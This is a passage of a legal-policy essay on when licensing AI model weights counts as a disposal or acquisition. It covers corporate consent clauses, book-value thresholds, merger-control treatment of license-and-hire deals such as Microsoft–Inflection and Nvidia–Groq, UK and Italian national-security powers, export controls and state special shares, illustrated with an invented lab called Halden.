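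Halden's license would fail this test because it is exclusive everywhere, including the United States. Halden could argue that the license still meets the condition about title. The lender could reply that US copyright law defines an exclusive license as a transfer of ownership, so the license of the inference code fails that condition too.

A more patient lab could dispose of much more by granting one partner the exclusive right to use its model in banking, another in medicine and a third in law, each under the exception for licenses that are exclusive in respects other than territory. Each license would be permissible on its own, but after enough of them the lab would have no valuable market left. Venture charters address this by counting a "series of related transactions" as one, but a lab that signed the licenses over three years with unconnected partners would argue that they were unrelated.

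The table shows how the main clauses apply to two deals by Halden. The first is its perpetual exclusive license to the cloud company. In the second, Halden delivers all its weights to five partners at full market price under non-exclusive licenses and continues its own business.

| Clause | Acts it covers | Minimum size | Exclusive license to one partner | Non-exclusive delivery to five partners |
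|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware section 271 | Sale, lease or exchange | All or substantially all assets | Uncertain | No |
| Venture capital charter | Also covers an exclusive license or other disposition | All or substantially all assets | Yes | Probably not |
| California nonprofit notice | Any disposal outside the usual course | All or substantially all of the nonprofit's assets | Only if a nonprofit owns the models | Probably not |
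| OpenAI Foundation's approval right | Deemed liquidation, or a sale | Substantially all assets for the first, material assets for the second | Probably | No, though the safety committee might object |
| J.Crew blocker | Transfers within the group, often including exclusive licenses | Material intellectual property | No | No |
| Venture loan | Any transfer except a permitted license | None | Yes | Probably not, if such licenses are ordinary business for Halden |

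The last column is the most worrying for anyone who wants a veto to protect control. Halden's second deal lets five more organizations run and retrain its models, and none of the asset clauses clearly applies. Those clauses were drafted to protect investors, lenders and charities from losing something valuable, and they treat non-exclusive licenses as ordinary sales, which is accurate for most software.

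### Why thresholds based on book value fail

A clause that covers the right acts can still miss a license if it measures the size of the disposal badly. Many clauses set the threshold as a percentage of the total assets on the company's balance sheet. That figure is easy to find and hard to dispute, but it leaves out most of what an AI lab owns.

Under US accounting rules, companies generally record research and development spending as an expense when it occurs. If a lab spends $5 billion on researchers and computing to develop a model, its profit falls by about $5 billion, but no $5 billion asset appears on its balance sheet. Companies can record some software development costs as an asset, but the recorded amount is usually only a small part of what a model is worth. Chips and buildings appear at cost, less depreciation.

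Suppose Halden has $100 billion of data centers on its books and records its models at $0.5 billion. A buyer would pay $300 billion for the models and $100 billion for the data centers. Halden has annual revenue of $40 billion, of which $36 billion comes from its models and $4 billion from renting out spare computing capacity. It then licenses every model to the cloud company for $30 billion. The size of the deal depends on the measure:

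| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book value of the models, as a share of total book assets | 0.5 ÷ 100.5 | 0.5% |
| Market value of the models, as a share of the market value of all assets | 300 ÷ 400 | 75% |
| Revenue from the models, as a share of total revenue | 36 ÷ 40 | 90% |
| License fee, as a share of total book assets | 30 ÷ 100.5 | 30% |

A clause requiring consent for disposals above 25% of book assets would not cover this license, because all of Halden's models together make up only 0.5% of its book assets.

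The problem gets worse as a lab grows. Each new data center adds to total assets and raises the dollar amount a disposal must reach, while the recorded value of the models hardly changes. Raising money has the same effect. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. That money alone would put a 25% threshold at about $33 billion.

Identical models can also have different book values if a lab built one and bought the other. If Halden bought a rival lab, it would have to record the rival's models at roughly their market value at the purchase date. Licensing those models might then need consent, even though licensing Halden's own, better models would not.

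A test based on the license fee would cover Halden's deal at $30 billion but not at $20 billion. The lab could therefore avoid a veto by accepting a lower price, even though the clause is meant to stop it from parting with its models too cheaply. A lab could also avoid the test by taking payment as royalties, which would leave no fixed fee to measure.

Revenue works well as a measure for models already on sale, but it gives a value of zero to a model that the lab has finished but not released, which may be its most capable. Market value is the right measure in principle, but someone, often the company's own board, has to estimate it with few sales of frontier models for comparison.

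Measuring revenue or profit as well as assets can help identify a material disposal. The Model Business Corporation Act, on which many states base their company law, requires a stockholder vote on a disposal that would leave the company without "a significant continuing business activity". A company can be certain of avoiding the vote only if the business it keeps accounted for at least 25% of its total assets and at least 25% of its revenue or pre-tax income. Halden would meet the asset threshold because it keeps its data centers. But its rental business brings in only 10% of its revenue, so Halden could rely on this rule only if that business earned at least 25% of its pre-tax income.

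Delaware's test is flexible enough to avoid the worst of the problem. Under *Gimbel*, a court can look beyond the balance sheet and consider how a deal affects the company's purpose. A judge could find that an AI lab without its models had lost its purpose, even if the accounts valued them at nothing. J.Crew blockers are also flexible, because they usually cover intellectual property that is "material" to the business as a whole instead of setting a percentage. This flexibility creates uncertainty, since the two sides may not know whether a license needed consent until a court has ruled. Many blockers reduce that uncertainty by letting the borrower decide in good faith what is material, although the borrower is also the party that wants to make the deal.

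## When merger authorities treat a license as an acquisition

A lab can negotiate with its investors and lenders over what counts as a disposal, but merger law applies whatever they agree. Most large economies require companies to report big acquisitions to a competition authority and wait before completing them. If those rules covered only purchases, a company could avoid them by taking an exclusive license to a rival's main product instead of buying the rival, and customers would still lose a competitor. Merger authorities have therefore had to decide when a license counts as an acquisition.

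Merger authorities aim to protect competition, so they look at what each company can do in the market after the deal. This test is a better guide for a veto that protects value than the patent cases about who can sue, because a lab that can no longer compete with its own model has usually lost most of what the model could earn.

### The US rule for drug licenses

In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government before they acquire shares or assets above a certain value. The act does not define "asset" or "acquire", but it lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which reviews mergers alongside the Justice Department, define its terms.

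Drug company deals led the FTC to consider when a license counts as an acquisition. A small company often discovers a promising compound but can't afford to take it through regulatory approval and market it. Neither the company nor its partner knows yet what the compound is worth, so they tend to agree on an exclusive license with royalties rather than a sale at a fixed price. Companies reported 6,487 transactions in the five years before the FTC wrote its rule on these licenses. Only 66 involved exclusive patent licenses, all for pharmaceuticals.

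FTC staff had long treated a license as an acquisition if it transferred the exclusive rights to "make, use, and sell", the same three rights the Supreme Court looked for in *Waterman*. But drug developers increasingly kept the right to manufacture, solely to supply the licensee. Under the old approach these licenses escaped review, even though only the licensee could sell the drug.

In a 2013 rule, available on GovInfo, the FTC asked whether the licensee receives "all commercially significant rights". These rights let only the licensee use the patent in a therapeutic area, such as neurology, or for a condition within it, such as Alzheimer's disease. The FTC reasoned that an exclusive license is "substantively the same as buying the patent" and can harm competition in the same way.

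The owner can keep several things without changing the result:

- **Limited manufacturing rights.** The owner may go on making the product, or even be the only company that makes it, as long as it supplies only the licensee.
- **Co-rights.** The owner may help develop, market and promote the product and take a share of the profits.
- **Other uses.** In one of the FTC's examples, the owner of an arthritis test licenses it exclusively for animals and keeps all the human uses. The license is still an acquisition of the veterinary part.

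The rule does not apply if the patent owner can still use the patent commercially for itself in the licensed area. It also excludes co-exclusive licenses, under which more than one company holds the rights, and agreements that grant only exclusive distribution rights to a product.

PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, sued to overturn the rule. It objected only that the FTC had singled out one industry, and didn't dispute that the licenses were acquisitions. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that objection in *Pharmaceutical Research v. FTC* (2015). Judge Edwards's opinion held that the FTC could write a rule for the only industry in which it had seen the problem.

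PhRMA never contested that an exclusive license is a purchase, so the ruling is weak authority for that point. The court also deferred to the FTC under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. If the FTC wrote a similar rule for AI models, judges would examine it more closely, though the agency's express power to define the act's terms would still help.

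### Applying the drug rule to a model

The 2013 rule covers only drug patents, but the FTC wrote that exclusive patent licenses in other industries "remain potentially reportable" and told companies to consult its staff. It added that the rule does not limit the much broader meaning of "asset" in the rest of merger law.

The FTC treated exclusive licenses as purchases mainly because only the licensee can then earn revenue from the asset. That reason applies equally to secret weights under a strictly exclusive license. A lab could still argue that its weights fall outside these rules because they are secrets, not patents, and the FTC did distinguish a license of patent rights from an ordinary technology license, which only lets a company use patented technology.

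The license that Halden, the invented lab, granted to its cloud partner fits this reasoning because it excludes even Halden. It would still fit if Halden ran the model on its own servers solely to supply the partner, or helped market the model for a share of the profits. But if Halden could sell the model to its own customers, the partner would no longer have exclusive commercial use, and the license would probably not be an acquisition.

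Under the FTC's approach, an owner that keeps selling has usually not made a transfer. Patent courts give far less weight to the owner's own use, as the case over Disney's candle patents showed. The FTC's rule seems better for judging what an owner has lost. It would also have excluded Microsoft's license from at least 2023, when OpenAI kept identical rights for itself.

The FTC's approach is also broader than the patent test because, under it, a license can be an acquisition of only part of an asset. By analogy with the arthritis test, a merger authority could treat an exclusive right to use Halden's model in medicine as a purchase of part of the model.

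### The European Union's turnover requirement

EU merger rules apply to a "concentration", which includes a lasting change in who controls a business. The European Commission (2008) explains in a notice that buying assets counts only if they amount to a business with a market presence and a turnover that can clearly be traced to it. A deal that transfers nothing but licenses of brands, patents or copyrights has to meet three conditions:

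1. The licenses are exclusive in at least one territory.
2. The activity that generates the turnover moves to the licensee.
3. The transfer is lasting.

On the third condition, the Commission refers to its guidance on control by contract. Such a contract must run for a very long time, and the party granting the rights ordinarily can't end it early. The contracts it cites as examples lasted eight to 15 years. A six-year exclusive license to a frontier model might therefore be too short, even though it could cover nearly all the model's commercial life.

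The turnover condition creates a gap for unreleased models. A lab that exclusively licensed its best model before launch would transfer no existing sales, so the license alone would probably not be a concentration. The US rule has no such gap, and most of the drug licenses it covers are for products that have not yet earned revenue.

Under the notice, non-exclusive licenses cannot constitute a business with a turnover "on their own". This leaves open how authorities would treat a non-exclusive license that a company takes along with other assets.

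Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Commission has published a draft overhaul of its merger guidelines, the first in two decades. Merger guidelines mainly concern how to judge a deal's effects on competition, so the 2008 notice remains the better guide to which licenses count as concentrations.

### The UK's "enterprise" test

The UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided the Microsoft and OpenAI case by asking who controlled OpenAI's policy. The CMA can also review a deal in which a company takes over part of another company's business without gaining any control over the company itself. The Enterprise Act 2002 calls that part an "enterprise", which it defines as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business".

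The UK Supreme Court explained what counts as an enterprise in 2015, in a case about the failed ferry operator SeaFrance. A company that acquires only what it could have obtained by buying equipment, hiring staff and acquiring other assets separately has bought "bare assets", and merger law does not apply. It has acquired an enterprise if it gains something extra because the assets had already been working together in a business. The CMA looks for "economic continuity", where the old activity carries on under the buyer.

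This test has no special rule for licenses, exclusive or otherwise. The table compares it with the American and European tests.

| | US rule for drug patents | EU notice | UK enterprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the acquirer must get | All commercially significant rights in at least one area of use | A business with a market turnover | At least part of the activities of a business |
| Whether a non-exclusive license can count | No | Not by itself | Yes, as part of a larger deal |
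| Minimum length | None stated | Lasting, usually a very long term | None stated |
| Whether the asset needs revenue | No | Yes | No, but the deal must pass a turnover or share-of-supply test |

### Microsoft's license from Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft signed agreements with Inflection, a startup that had built its own AI models and a chatbot called Pi. The agreements included a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property. Microsoft also hired almost all of Inflection's staff, and Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment to waive any legal claims over the hiring. PYMNTS puts the whole arrangement at $650 million.

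The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (September 2024) concluded that Microsoft had acquired an enterprise. The license covered all of Inflection's intellectual property relevant to developing models and chatbots. The license, the staff and their know-how together let Microsoft continue Inflection's work on consumer AI products. Microsoft could not have assembled a team with established projects and shared ways of working by recruiting people one at a time.

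The CMA said that acquiring the team and its know-how would have been enough by itself, and that the license "reinforces" the conclusion. The decision therefore does not establish that a non-exclusive license on its own counts as an acquisition.

But the CMA's reasoning explains why keeping the right to license others may be worth little. AI technology can quickly become obsolete, so existing intellectual property is unlikely to stay competitive unless an expert team keeps developing it. If a model's value halves every year, as in the earlier calculation, a licensor that stops improving it would have an eighth of the original value left to license after three years.

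The European Commission (2024) took a similar view two weeks later. It considered that the deal involved all the assets necessary to transfer Inflection's position in the markets for AI models and chatbots, and so amounted to a concentration. This is compatible with the 2008 notice, because Microsoft took the license along with everything else it needed. The Commission also relied on Inflection's announcement that it would switch to a different business, building AI systems for corporate customers.

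In November 2024, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, also described the hiring of Inflection's employees and the terms for using its key intellectual property as "a de facto takeover" (*Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany*, 2024).

None of these findings stopped the deal:

- **United Kingdom.** The CMA cleared it because Pi had too few users to put much competitive pressure on Microsoft, OpenAI or anyone else.
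- **European Union.** The deal was below the EU's size thresholds, so the Commission depended on requests from member states to review it. Seven made requests, then withdrew them after the EU's highest court ruled in *Illumina/GRAIL* that a country can't refer a deal that it has no power to review itself.
- **Germany.** The price exceeded the €400 million threshold, but Pi had too few German users for the Bundeskartellamt to have jurisdiction.

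Because the deal went ahead, Microsoft had little reason to challenge the findings, and they remain the views of regulators rather than courts. The findings also show a weakness that merger law shares with clauses based on book value. A young AI company can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars before it has enough sales or users to meet a size threshold.

### Three more non-exclusive licenses

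Google made a similar deal in August 2024 with Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. It took a non-exclusive license to the company's language model technology and hired its two founders, both former Google employees. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion. Character.AI kept its app and its remaining staff, but said it would use other companies' models more.

In July 2025 Google took a non-exclusive license to the technology of Windsurf, an AI coding company, and hired its two co-founders and members of its research team. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) describe the license and hires in a letter to the US merger authorities. Google reportedly paid about $2.4 billion. Within days Cognition, another AI coding company, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including its product, brand and intellectual property.

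In the largest of these deals, in December 2025, Nvidia took a non-exclusive license to the technology of Groq, a startup whose chips run trained AI models, and hired several of its executives. Two of the senators who wrote about Windsurf, Warren and Blumenthal (2026), put the price at $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, the lower figure may leave out the value of the hiring arrangements, but nobody has confirmed this.

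Groq's cloud business continues under new leadership, according to Barchart's *As Lawmakers Zero In on Nvidia-Groq Deal, Should You Be Worried*. The company has since been trying to raise $650 million to rebuild.

| License | Reported price | What the licensor kept |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection, 2024 | $650 million for the whole arrangement | Title, the Pi chatbot and a new business serving companies |
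| Google–Character.AI, 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Title and the app, with more reliance on outside models |
| Google–Windsurf, 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Title and the product, which it then sold to Cognition |
| Nvidia–Groq, 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Title and the cloud business |

The prices are some evidence that these were not ordinary licenses. A company should pay less for technology if the owner can also license it to competitors, so a very high price suggests that the licensee either didn't expect that to happen or was also paying for something else. The evidence is limited because the companies have not said how much of each payment was for the license.

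Inflection used the license fee to pay investors, who were to receive 1.5 times what they had put in, according to a source quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*. Companies normally spend licensing income on their business, and investors usually get their money back with a profit when someone buys the company. For Inflection's investors, the deal therefore worked much like a sale, but a venture capital charter that mentioned only exclusive licenses might not have covered it.

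### The argument that these are ordinary licenses

Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection still owned all its products and intellectual property and could license them to anyone, so Inflection controlled their commercial future. Microsoft said it had taken the license only so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. It also argued that it had acquired mere "factors of production", because it had no interest in a second chatbot and did not continue Inflection's business as a whole.

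The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology platforms to tell the Commission about planned concentrations involving digital services. Microsoft reported the Inflection deal to the Commission but maintained that it was not a concentration, according to Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval*.

Nvidia can make the same points about Groq, which still exists and can license its chip designs to others. A company spokesperson called the deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed". The Next Web points out that this defends the outcome but does not address whether Nvidia chose the structure to avoid review.

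The CMA replied to Microsoft that the economic substance mattered more than the legal form. Inflection kept its intellectual property and the legal right to exploit it, but lost much of its ability to do so. It needed help, and a separate agreement required Microsoft to make some of Inflection's former staff available to support it during a transition period.

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, criticized the Groq deal more bluntly, writing that a non-exclusive license "may keep the fiction of competition alive".

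"Fiction" is too strong a word for all four deals. Windsurf still had something Cognition thought worth buying, which it could not have sold if Google had already acquired it. Warren and Blumenthal also overstate the Groq deal when their letter describes it as giving Nvidia "all of Groq's assets", since Groq kept title to its technology and a working cloud business. But the firms' argument is still insufficient, because a right to license others protects an owner only if it can still offer them something they want. An owner that can no longer improve its technology may soon have nothing to offer.

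The UK's other decisions on AI partnerships fit this distinction. Macfarlanes' *Competition law at a technological inflection point* explains that the CMA found Microsoft's deal with the French developer Mistral was not a merger, partly because the distribution and computing arrangements were non-exclusive. Microsoft's potential stake was also under 1%, and it had no board seat. Weil reports that non-exclusive terms were similarly important when the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Mistral and Anthropic went on developing and selling their own models, so they could use their freedom to deal with others.

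An exclusive license can be an acquisition by itself, but a non-exclusive license is one only if it comes with enough of the business for the licensee to take over the licensor's place in the market. If Halden granted a non-exclusive license and kept its researchers, customers and plans, the license would not be an acquisition under any of the European findings.

### US inquiries since 2025

American authorities started by studying partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, and in January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained, in varying combinations, a share of the developers' revenue, consultation rights, exclusivity, and access to intellectual property and technical information. They warned that such terms could make it harder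 for developers to change partners and could give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lacked.

The report reaches no conclusion on whether any of the partnerships was an acquisition or broke the law. It helps in judging a license mainly because it covers the surrounding terms. A developer's contract may let it license its models elsewhere, but the developer may have promised to spend so much with one cloud company that it can't easily do so.

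A year later, on January 16, 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced that the agency would investigate license-and-hire deals, as Warren and colleagues note in their letter.

The Justice Department opened an investigation into Nvidia's license from Groq shortly after the companies announced the deal, and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to a September 2026 New York Times report summarized by Reuters. The department is examining whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia has since used a similar structure with Poolside, an AI developer, paying $6 billion to license its "model factory" and hiring 109 of its staff.

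Nvidia has a good technical argument that it had nothing to report. Even before the 2013 drug rule, US companies did not have to notify the government of non-exclusive patent licenses, as Mondaq's *Changes to FTC Premerger Rules Expand HSR Notification Requirements* explains. The FTC kept that position in the rule, reasoning that a non-exclusive license transfers no exclusive patent rights.

The government could respond in two ways. Under section 801.90 of the merger notification rules, the authorities disregard any transaction or other device that companies use to avoid reporting, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. Relying on this rule would require evidence of Nvidia's purpose, which may be why the department asked for documents and other information. The government can also challenge an acquisition that harms competition, whether or not the companies had to report it, but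 it would have to persuade a court that the license and the hiring together amounted to an acquisition of Groq's assets.

The Next Web considers the department unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal, though it could seek fines. Such a license would be hard to undo anyway, because Nvidia's engineers can't forget the designs they have studied.

A merger review would also do little to help a veto holder control where a model goes. If Halden's five non-exclusive partners all started selling its model, a competition authority would probably welcome the change, because customers could choose among six sellers instead of one. A government that objected to one of the partners would have to rely on its national security powers or on a special share in Halden.

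## How national security laws and state special shares treat licenses

Some governments can block a license without showing that it amounts to a sale. In the United Kingdom and Italy, ministers can review a right to use sensitive technology even if the owner keeps title and can license the technology to others. The US Congress considered a similar rule in 2017 but relied on export controls instead. Special shares, which give a state consent rights over one company, vary much more, and some would not cover a license at all.

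### The United Kingdom's test of use

Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2021), ministers can "call in" an acquisition that may threaten national security, then block it or attach conditions. The Act covers acquisitions of assets as well as companies. Under section 9, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest in it, or in relation to it, that lets the person do either of two things:

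- use the asset, or use it more than before
- direct or control how others use it, or do so more than before

"Use" includes exploiting, altering and destroying the asset. Covered assets include ideas, information and techniques with economic value, and the Act gives trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software as examples. Model weights easily fit this description, whether or not copyright protects them.

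Nadhim Zahawi, the minister who took this section through committee in December 2020, said the power would guard against hostile actors acquiring control of sensitive assets "as an alternative to acquiring the business which owns them" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 9*, 2020). He did not expect ministers to call in asset deals routinely.

The first deal the government blocked under the Act was nevertheless a license. The University of Manchester had agreed to let Beijing Infinite Vision Technology use its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision-sensing technology to develop, manufacture and sell products. On July 20, 2022, the business secretary blocked the deal on the grounds that the technology had both civilian and military uses and that security risks would arise when the intellectual property reached the Chinese company. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) states, "This grant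 of a licence constitutes a trigger event under section 9(1)". A trigger event is an acquisition of control that ministers can review.

The notice does not mention whether the license was exclusive, how long it lasted or what it cost. Those facts would have been central in a patent or tax case, but none of them affects whether a license falls under section 9. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act* guidance for universities confirms that exclusive and non-exclusive licenses both count. In one of its examples, a company takes up an option for a non-exclusive license to a university's research, and ministers could call in the license even though the university goes on using the research itself.

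In January 2023 the government varied the Manchester order to clarify the university's obligations regarding its employees. The university could now share the technology in certain circumstances if the business secretary agreed, according to the UK government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023). The license stayed blocked. Such an order can therefore restrict what an owner does with its technology after the original deal has failed.

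Section 9 would cover both deals by Halden, the invented lab, even though asset clauses in charters and loan agreements treated them differently. The exclusive license to the cloud company and the five non-exclusive deliveries each give the recipient a right to use the weights. Halden would not have to be British, because foreign intellectual property is covered if its owner uses it in connection with activities in the UK or to supply customers there, as most frontier labs do.

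The phrase "to a greater extent" also covers amendments. In October 2025, OpenAI extended Microsoft's rights to cover models developed after AGI. A clause worded like section 9 would have applied, because Microsoft gained new rights of use. The April 2026 amendment only made Microsoft's rights less exclusive, so it would probably not have counted as a new gain of control by Microsoft. But any other company that then received the weights would have gained control of them under the Act.

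Rights to models that do not exist yet are harder to classify. If an agreement lets a company take a later step that would give it control, the agreement's treatment under section 12 depends on all the circumstances, including how likely the company is to take that step. A partner that is certain to receive each new model is therefore in a different position from one with an option it may never use.

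### The cost of such a broad definition

Read literally, section 9 covers much ordinary business. A law firm that pays to send questions to a model on the lab's servers has acquired a right that lets it use the model. The Act exempts individuals acting outside their trade or business, which excludes most consumers but not the law firm. Parliament relied on ministers' discretion to keep other ordinary deals out of review, since ministers can call in a deal only if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security.

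The UK government rarely intervenes. In the year to March 2026 it received 1,324 notifications and let 98.9% of transactions proceed without intervention, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026). It issued nine final orders, and Katten, another law firm, notes that eight of them allowed the deal to go ahead with conditions. These figures cover companies as well as assets, so they don't show how often the government reviews licenses.

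The holder of a private veto could not easily copy this approach. Ministers answer to Parliament and the courts for how they use their discretion, and they have officials to sort through more than a thousand notifications. A foundation with a few directors would lack the staff to review every customer contract and would have little reason to do so.

The government also has to find out about a license before it can act. Buyers must notify it of some acquisitions of companies in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, but not of asset deals. It learned of the Manchester license through a voluntary notification, as Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) points out. Ministers can use regulations to make notification compulsory for particular kinds of asset. The reforms Goodwin describes concern the existing compulsory regime, which the government has proposed to narrow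 for AI.

Ministers can also call in a completed deal and order the parties to unwind it, but by then a partner with the weights may already have used them to train its own models.

Section 9 also protects only national security, although a veto can protect an asset's value too. If Halden licensed its model to a trusted British company for a tenth of its value, ministers would have no security reason to object, and the Act gives them no power to ask for a better price.

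### Italy's veto over rights of use

Italy's "golden power" decree expressly mentions rights of use. The decree, which UNCTAD's *Decreto-legge 15 marzo 2012, n. 21* (2012) reproduces with amendments up to 2019, has separate rules for defense companies and for other strategic sectors.

For companies with strategic defense and national security activities, the Italian government can veto transfers of ownership or use rights over "tangible or intangible goods" (in translation). It can also veto a company's acceptance of constraints on how it uses those goods. The second power would be unusually useful against an exclusive license, because a lab that promises to license nobody else gives its partner no additional access to the model but limits its own use of it. Under the Italian wording, that promise alone could need review.

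In the other strategic sectors, the decree requires a company to notify the government of any decision or transaction that has the effect of changing the ownership, control or availability of a strategic asset. For the technologies added under EU investment rules, which include AI and robotics, the 2019 text applies this requirement to changes in favor of a party from outside the EU. Availability matters most for licenses, because a license can change who has an asset at their disposal without changing who owns it.

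The company must notify the government within ten days and before carrying out the deal, and the government then normally has 45 days to decide. A deal that breaks the rules is void. The government can order the parties to restore the earlier position at their own expense and can impose a fine of up to twice the deal's value, with a minimum of 1% of turnover.

The Italian government used these powers against a software license in 2022. Efort, a Chinese maker of industrial robots, owned 40% of Robox, an Italian company with 38 employees that designs electronic controls for robots. The two companies agreed on a deal with two parts:

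| Part of the deal | Price |
|---|---|
| Efort raises its stake in Robox from 40% to 49% | €2 million |
| Efort receives a technical license to Robox source code and files | About €1 million |

Prime Minister Mario Draghi's government vetoed the technology transfer but did not object to the larger shareholding, according to a source quoted by Fonte and Cao (2022) in *Italy's PM Draghi vetoes technology transfer to China*. Efort mentioned the veto in its filing but did not specify which part of the transaction it covered. Efort's board said the whole transaction had failed to win approval, according to a statement quoted by the Italian news site Decode39.

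The accounts are compatible if the government objected only to the license and the share purchase then fell through. Decode39's *Rome remains vigilant on strategic assets, wards off takeovers* supports that reading, since it reports that the veto "also ended up preventing" Efort from raising its stake. Of the 608 transactions companies notified in 2022, this was the only one the government vetoed outright, though it also opposed three purchases. If the source was right, Italy was prepared to let a Chinese company own almost half of Robox but not read the source code.

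Efort later sought a narrower deal, a non-exclusive license to a software library from Robox. Giorgia Meloni's government imposed limits on that deal too, according to Decode39's *Rome deploys special powers over Beijing's aims on Italian robotics*. This is the second European example, after the British guidance, of a government treating a non-exclusive license as a security matter.

Italy's government, like Britain's, usually lets deals through. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri's *Relazione concernente l'attività svolta sulla base dei poteri speciali* (2026), its annual report to parliament, reports 903 notifications in 2025. The government blocked two deals and attached conditions to 29, not counting telecom companies' 5G plans. Such conditions can protect particular intellectual property rights and a company's research, so a government can approve an investment and still restrict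 what technology the investor receives.

But the broad definition also leads companies to file unnecessary notifications. The government decided that 443 of the 903 notifications fell outside the decree. Companies that risk heavy fines and void contracts tend to notify when in doubt, and a lab under a similarly worded veto would probably do the same.

### Why Congress chose export controls

In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks. Its reviews traditionally covered deals that gave a foreigner control of a US business, so a foreign company that wanted only the technology could try to get it through a license or joint venture instead.

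In November 2017, Senator John Cornyn and Representative Robert Pittenger introduced bills to close this gap. The bills would have let CFIUS review any type of arrangement through which a US critical technology company contributed "both intellectual property and associated support" to a foreign person, except ordinary customer relationships. Cornyn was mainly worried about Chinese companies using joint ventures to learn how to make American technology themselves.

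IBM and other technology companies objected that American firms license technology abroad constantly, often with training and technical help. CFIUS would have had to examine many routine deals, and foreign competitors who faced no such review could have taken the business. The companies also argued that export controls already governed which technology could go to which country, and that a second review of the same transfer would add delay but little security.

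Congress largely accepted this argument. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, enacted in August 2018, expanded CFIUS's powers over some minority investments but left out the clause on intellectual property. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act alongside it, and section 1758 of that act required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed new controls.

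Export controls apply to the movement of technology, so an owner cannot avoid them by licensing the technology and keeping title. If a technology is controlled for a given destination, a US company needs permission to send it there, whether under a sale, an exclusive or non-exclusive license, or no contract at all. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

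The two approaches differ more for model weights than they did for the industrial technology Congress had in mind:

- **Support.** The 2017 clause required intellectual property and support together. If a lab had delivered weights and inference code without any support, the clause might not have applied. An export control on weights would apply to it.
- **Domestic deals.** Export controls ordinarily have no effect when one American company licenses a model to another and runs it in the United States. Microsoft's license from OpenAI would have raised an export question only if somebody sent the weights abroad or gave foreign nationals access to them.
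- **A lab's own transfers.** A lab that copies its weights to its own data center overseas has exported them, though it has disposed of nothing.

An export control also applies only if the government has listed the technology. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish their weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May, before most companies had to comply, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A consent right written into a lab's charter stays in place when an administration changes its export policy, and it can also cover licenses to domestic partners.

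### What existing special shares cover

Special shares put the state's consent right in the company's constitution, so the scope of that right depends on the wording chosen for that company. Governments mostly wrote these shares with factories, pipelines and takeovers in mind.

The British government's special share in the engine maker Rolls-Royce protects rules on foreign shareholding and directors' nationality, and gives the government a say over disposals of a material part of the group or of its nuclear business. If Rolls-Royce permanently licensed its submarine reactor technology to one company and left that business, the government could reasonably call that a disposal. A non-exclusive license would be hard to call a disposal, since Rolls-Royce would still have its nuclear business.

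The UK government holds much broader powers over **QinetiQ**, a defense research company it created from its own laboratories. It can veto "any contract, transaction, arrangement or activity" that it considers contrary to Britain's defense or security interests. A license is a contract, so the government can veto one without proving that QinetiQ has disposed of anything. However, QinetiQ does not have to ask for consent to each license.

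QinetiQ also has a separate arrangement for "strategic assets", which are mostly testing and research facilities. It needs the Ministry of Defence's consent to dispose of, destroy or close them, and the government has a right to buy them if QinetiQ wants to sell. These terms protect Britain's access to a test range, but they would do little to restrict a license that left the range open and let someone else use the research done there.

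**France.** The *action spécifique* gives the state different powers at each company. At Thales, the defense electronics group, the state can oppose the sale or pledging of listed assets, chiefly holdings in important subsidiaries. A license of Thales technology would not sell or pledge those holdings. At Engie, the energy company, the state can oppose decisions that directly or indirectly sell certain physical assets in any form, such as gas pipelines and storage sites, transfer their operation, pledge them or change their intended use, if the decision threatens France's energy supply.

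The phrase "transfer their operation" is the part of Engie's terms most relevant to AI. It means the state could object if a company leased a pipeline to an outside operator for decades, even though the company still owned it. Applied to weights, the phrase would cover a strictly exclusive license like Halden's, because the partner takes over running the model. It would fit a non-exclusive delivery less well, since the lab keeps running its own copy, and people drafting terms for pipelines had no reason to plan for two operators each having the whole asset.

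**US Steel.** The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed decisions that need consent from the president or the president's designee, including moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, changing the company's name, cutting promised investments, moving production or jobs abroad, and closing or idling plants before agreed dates. He did not list licensing the company's technology. A license to a foreign steelmaker could still need consent if US Steel moved production abroad as part of the same deal.

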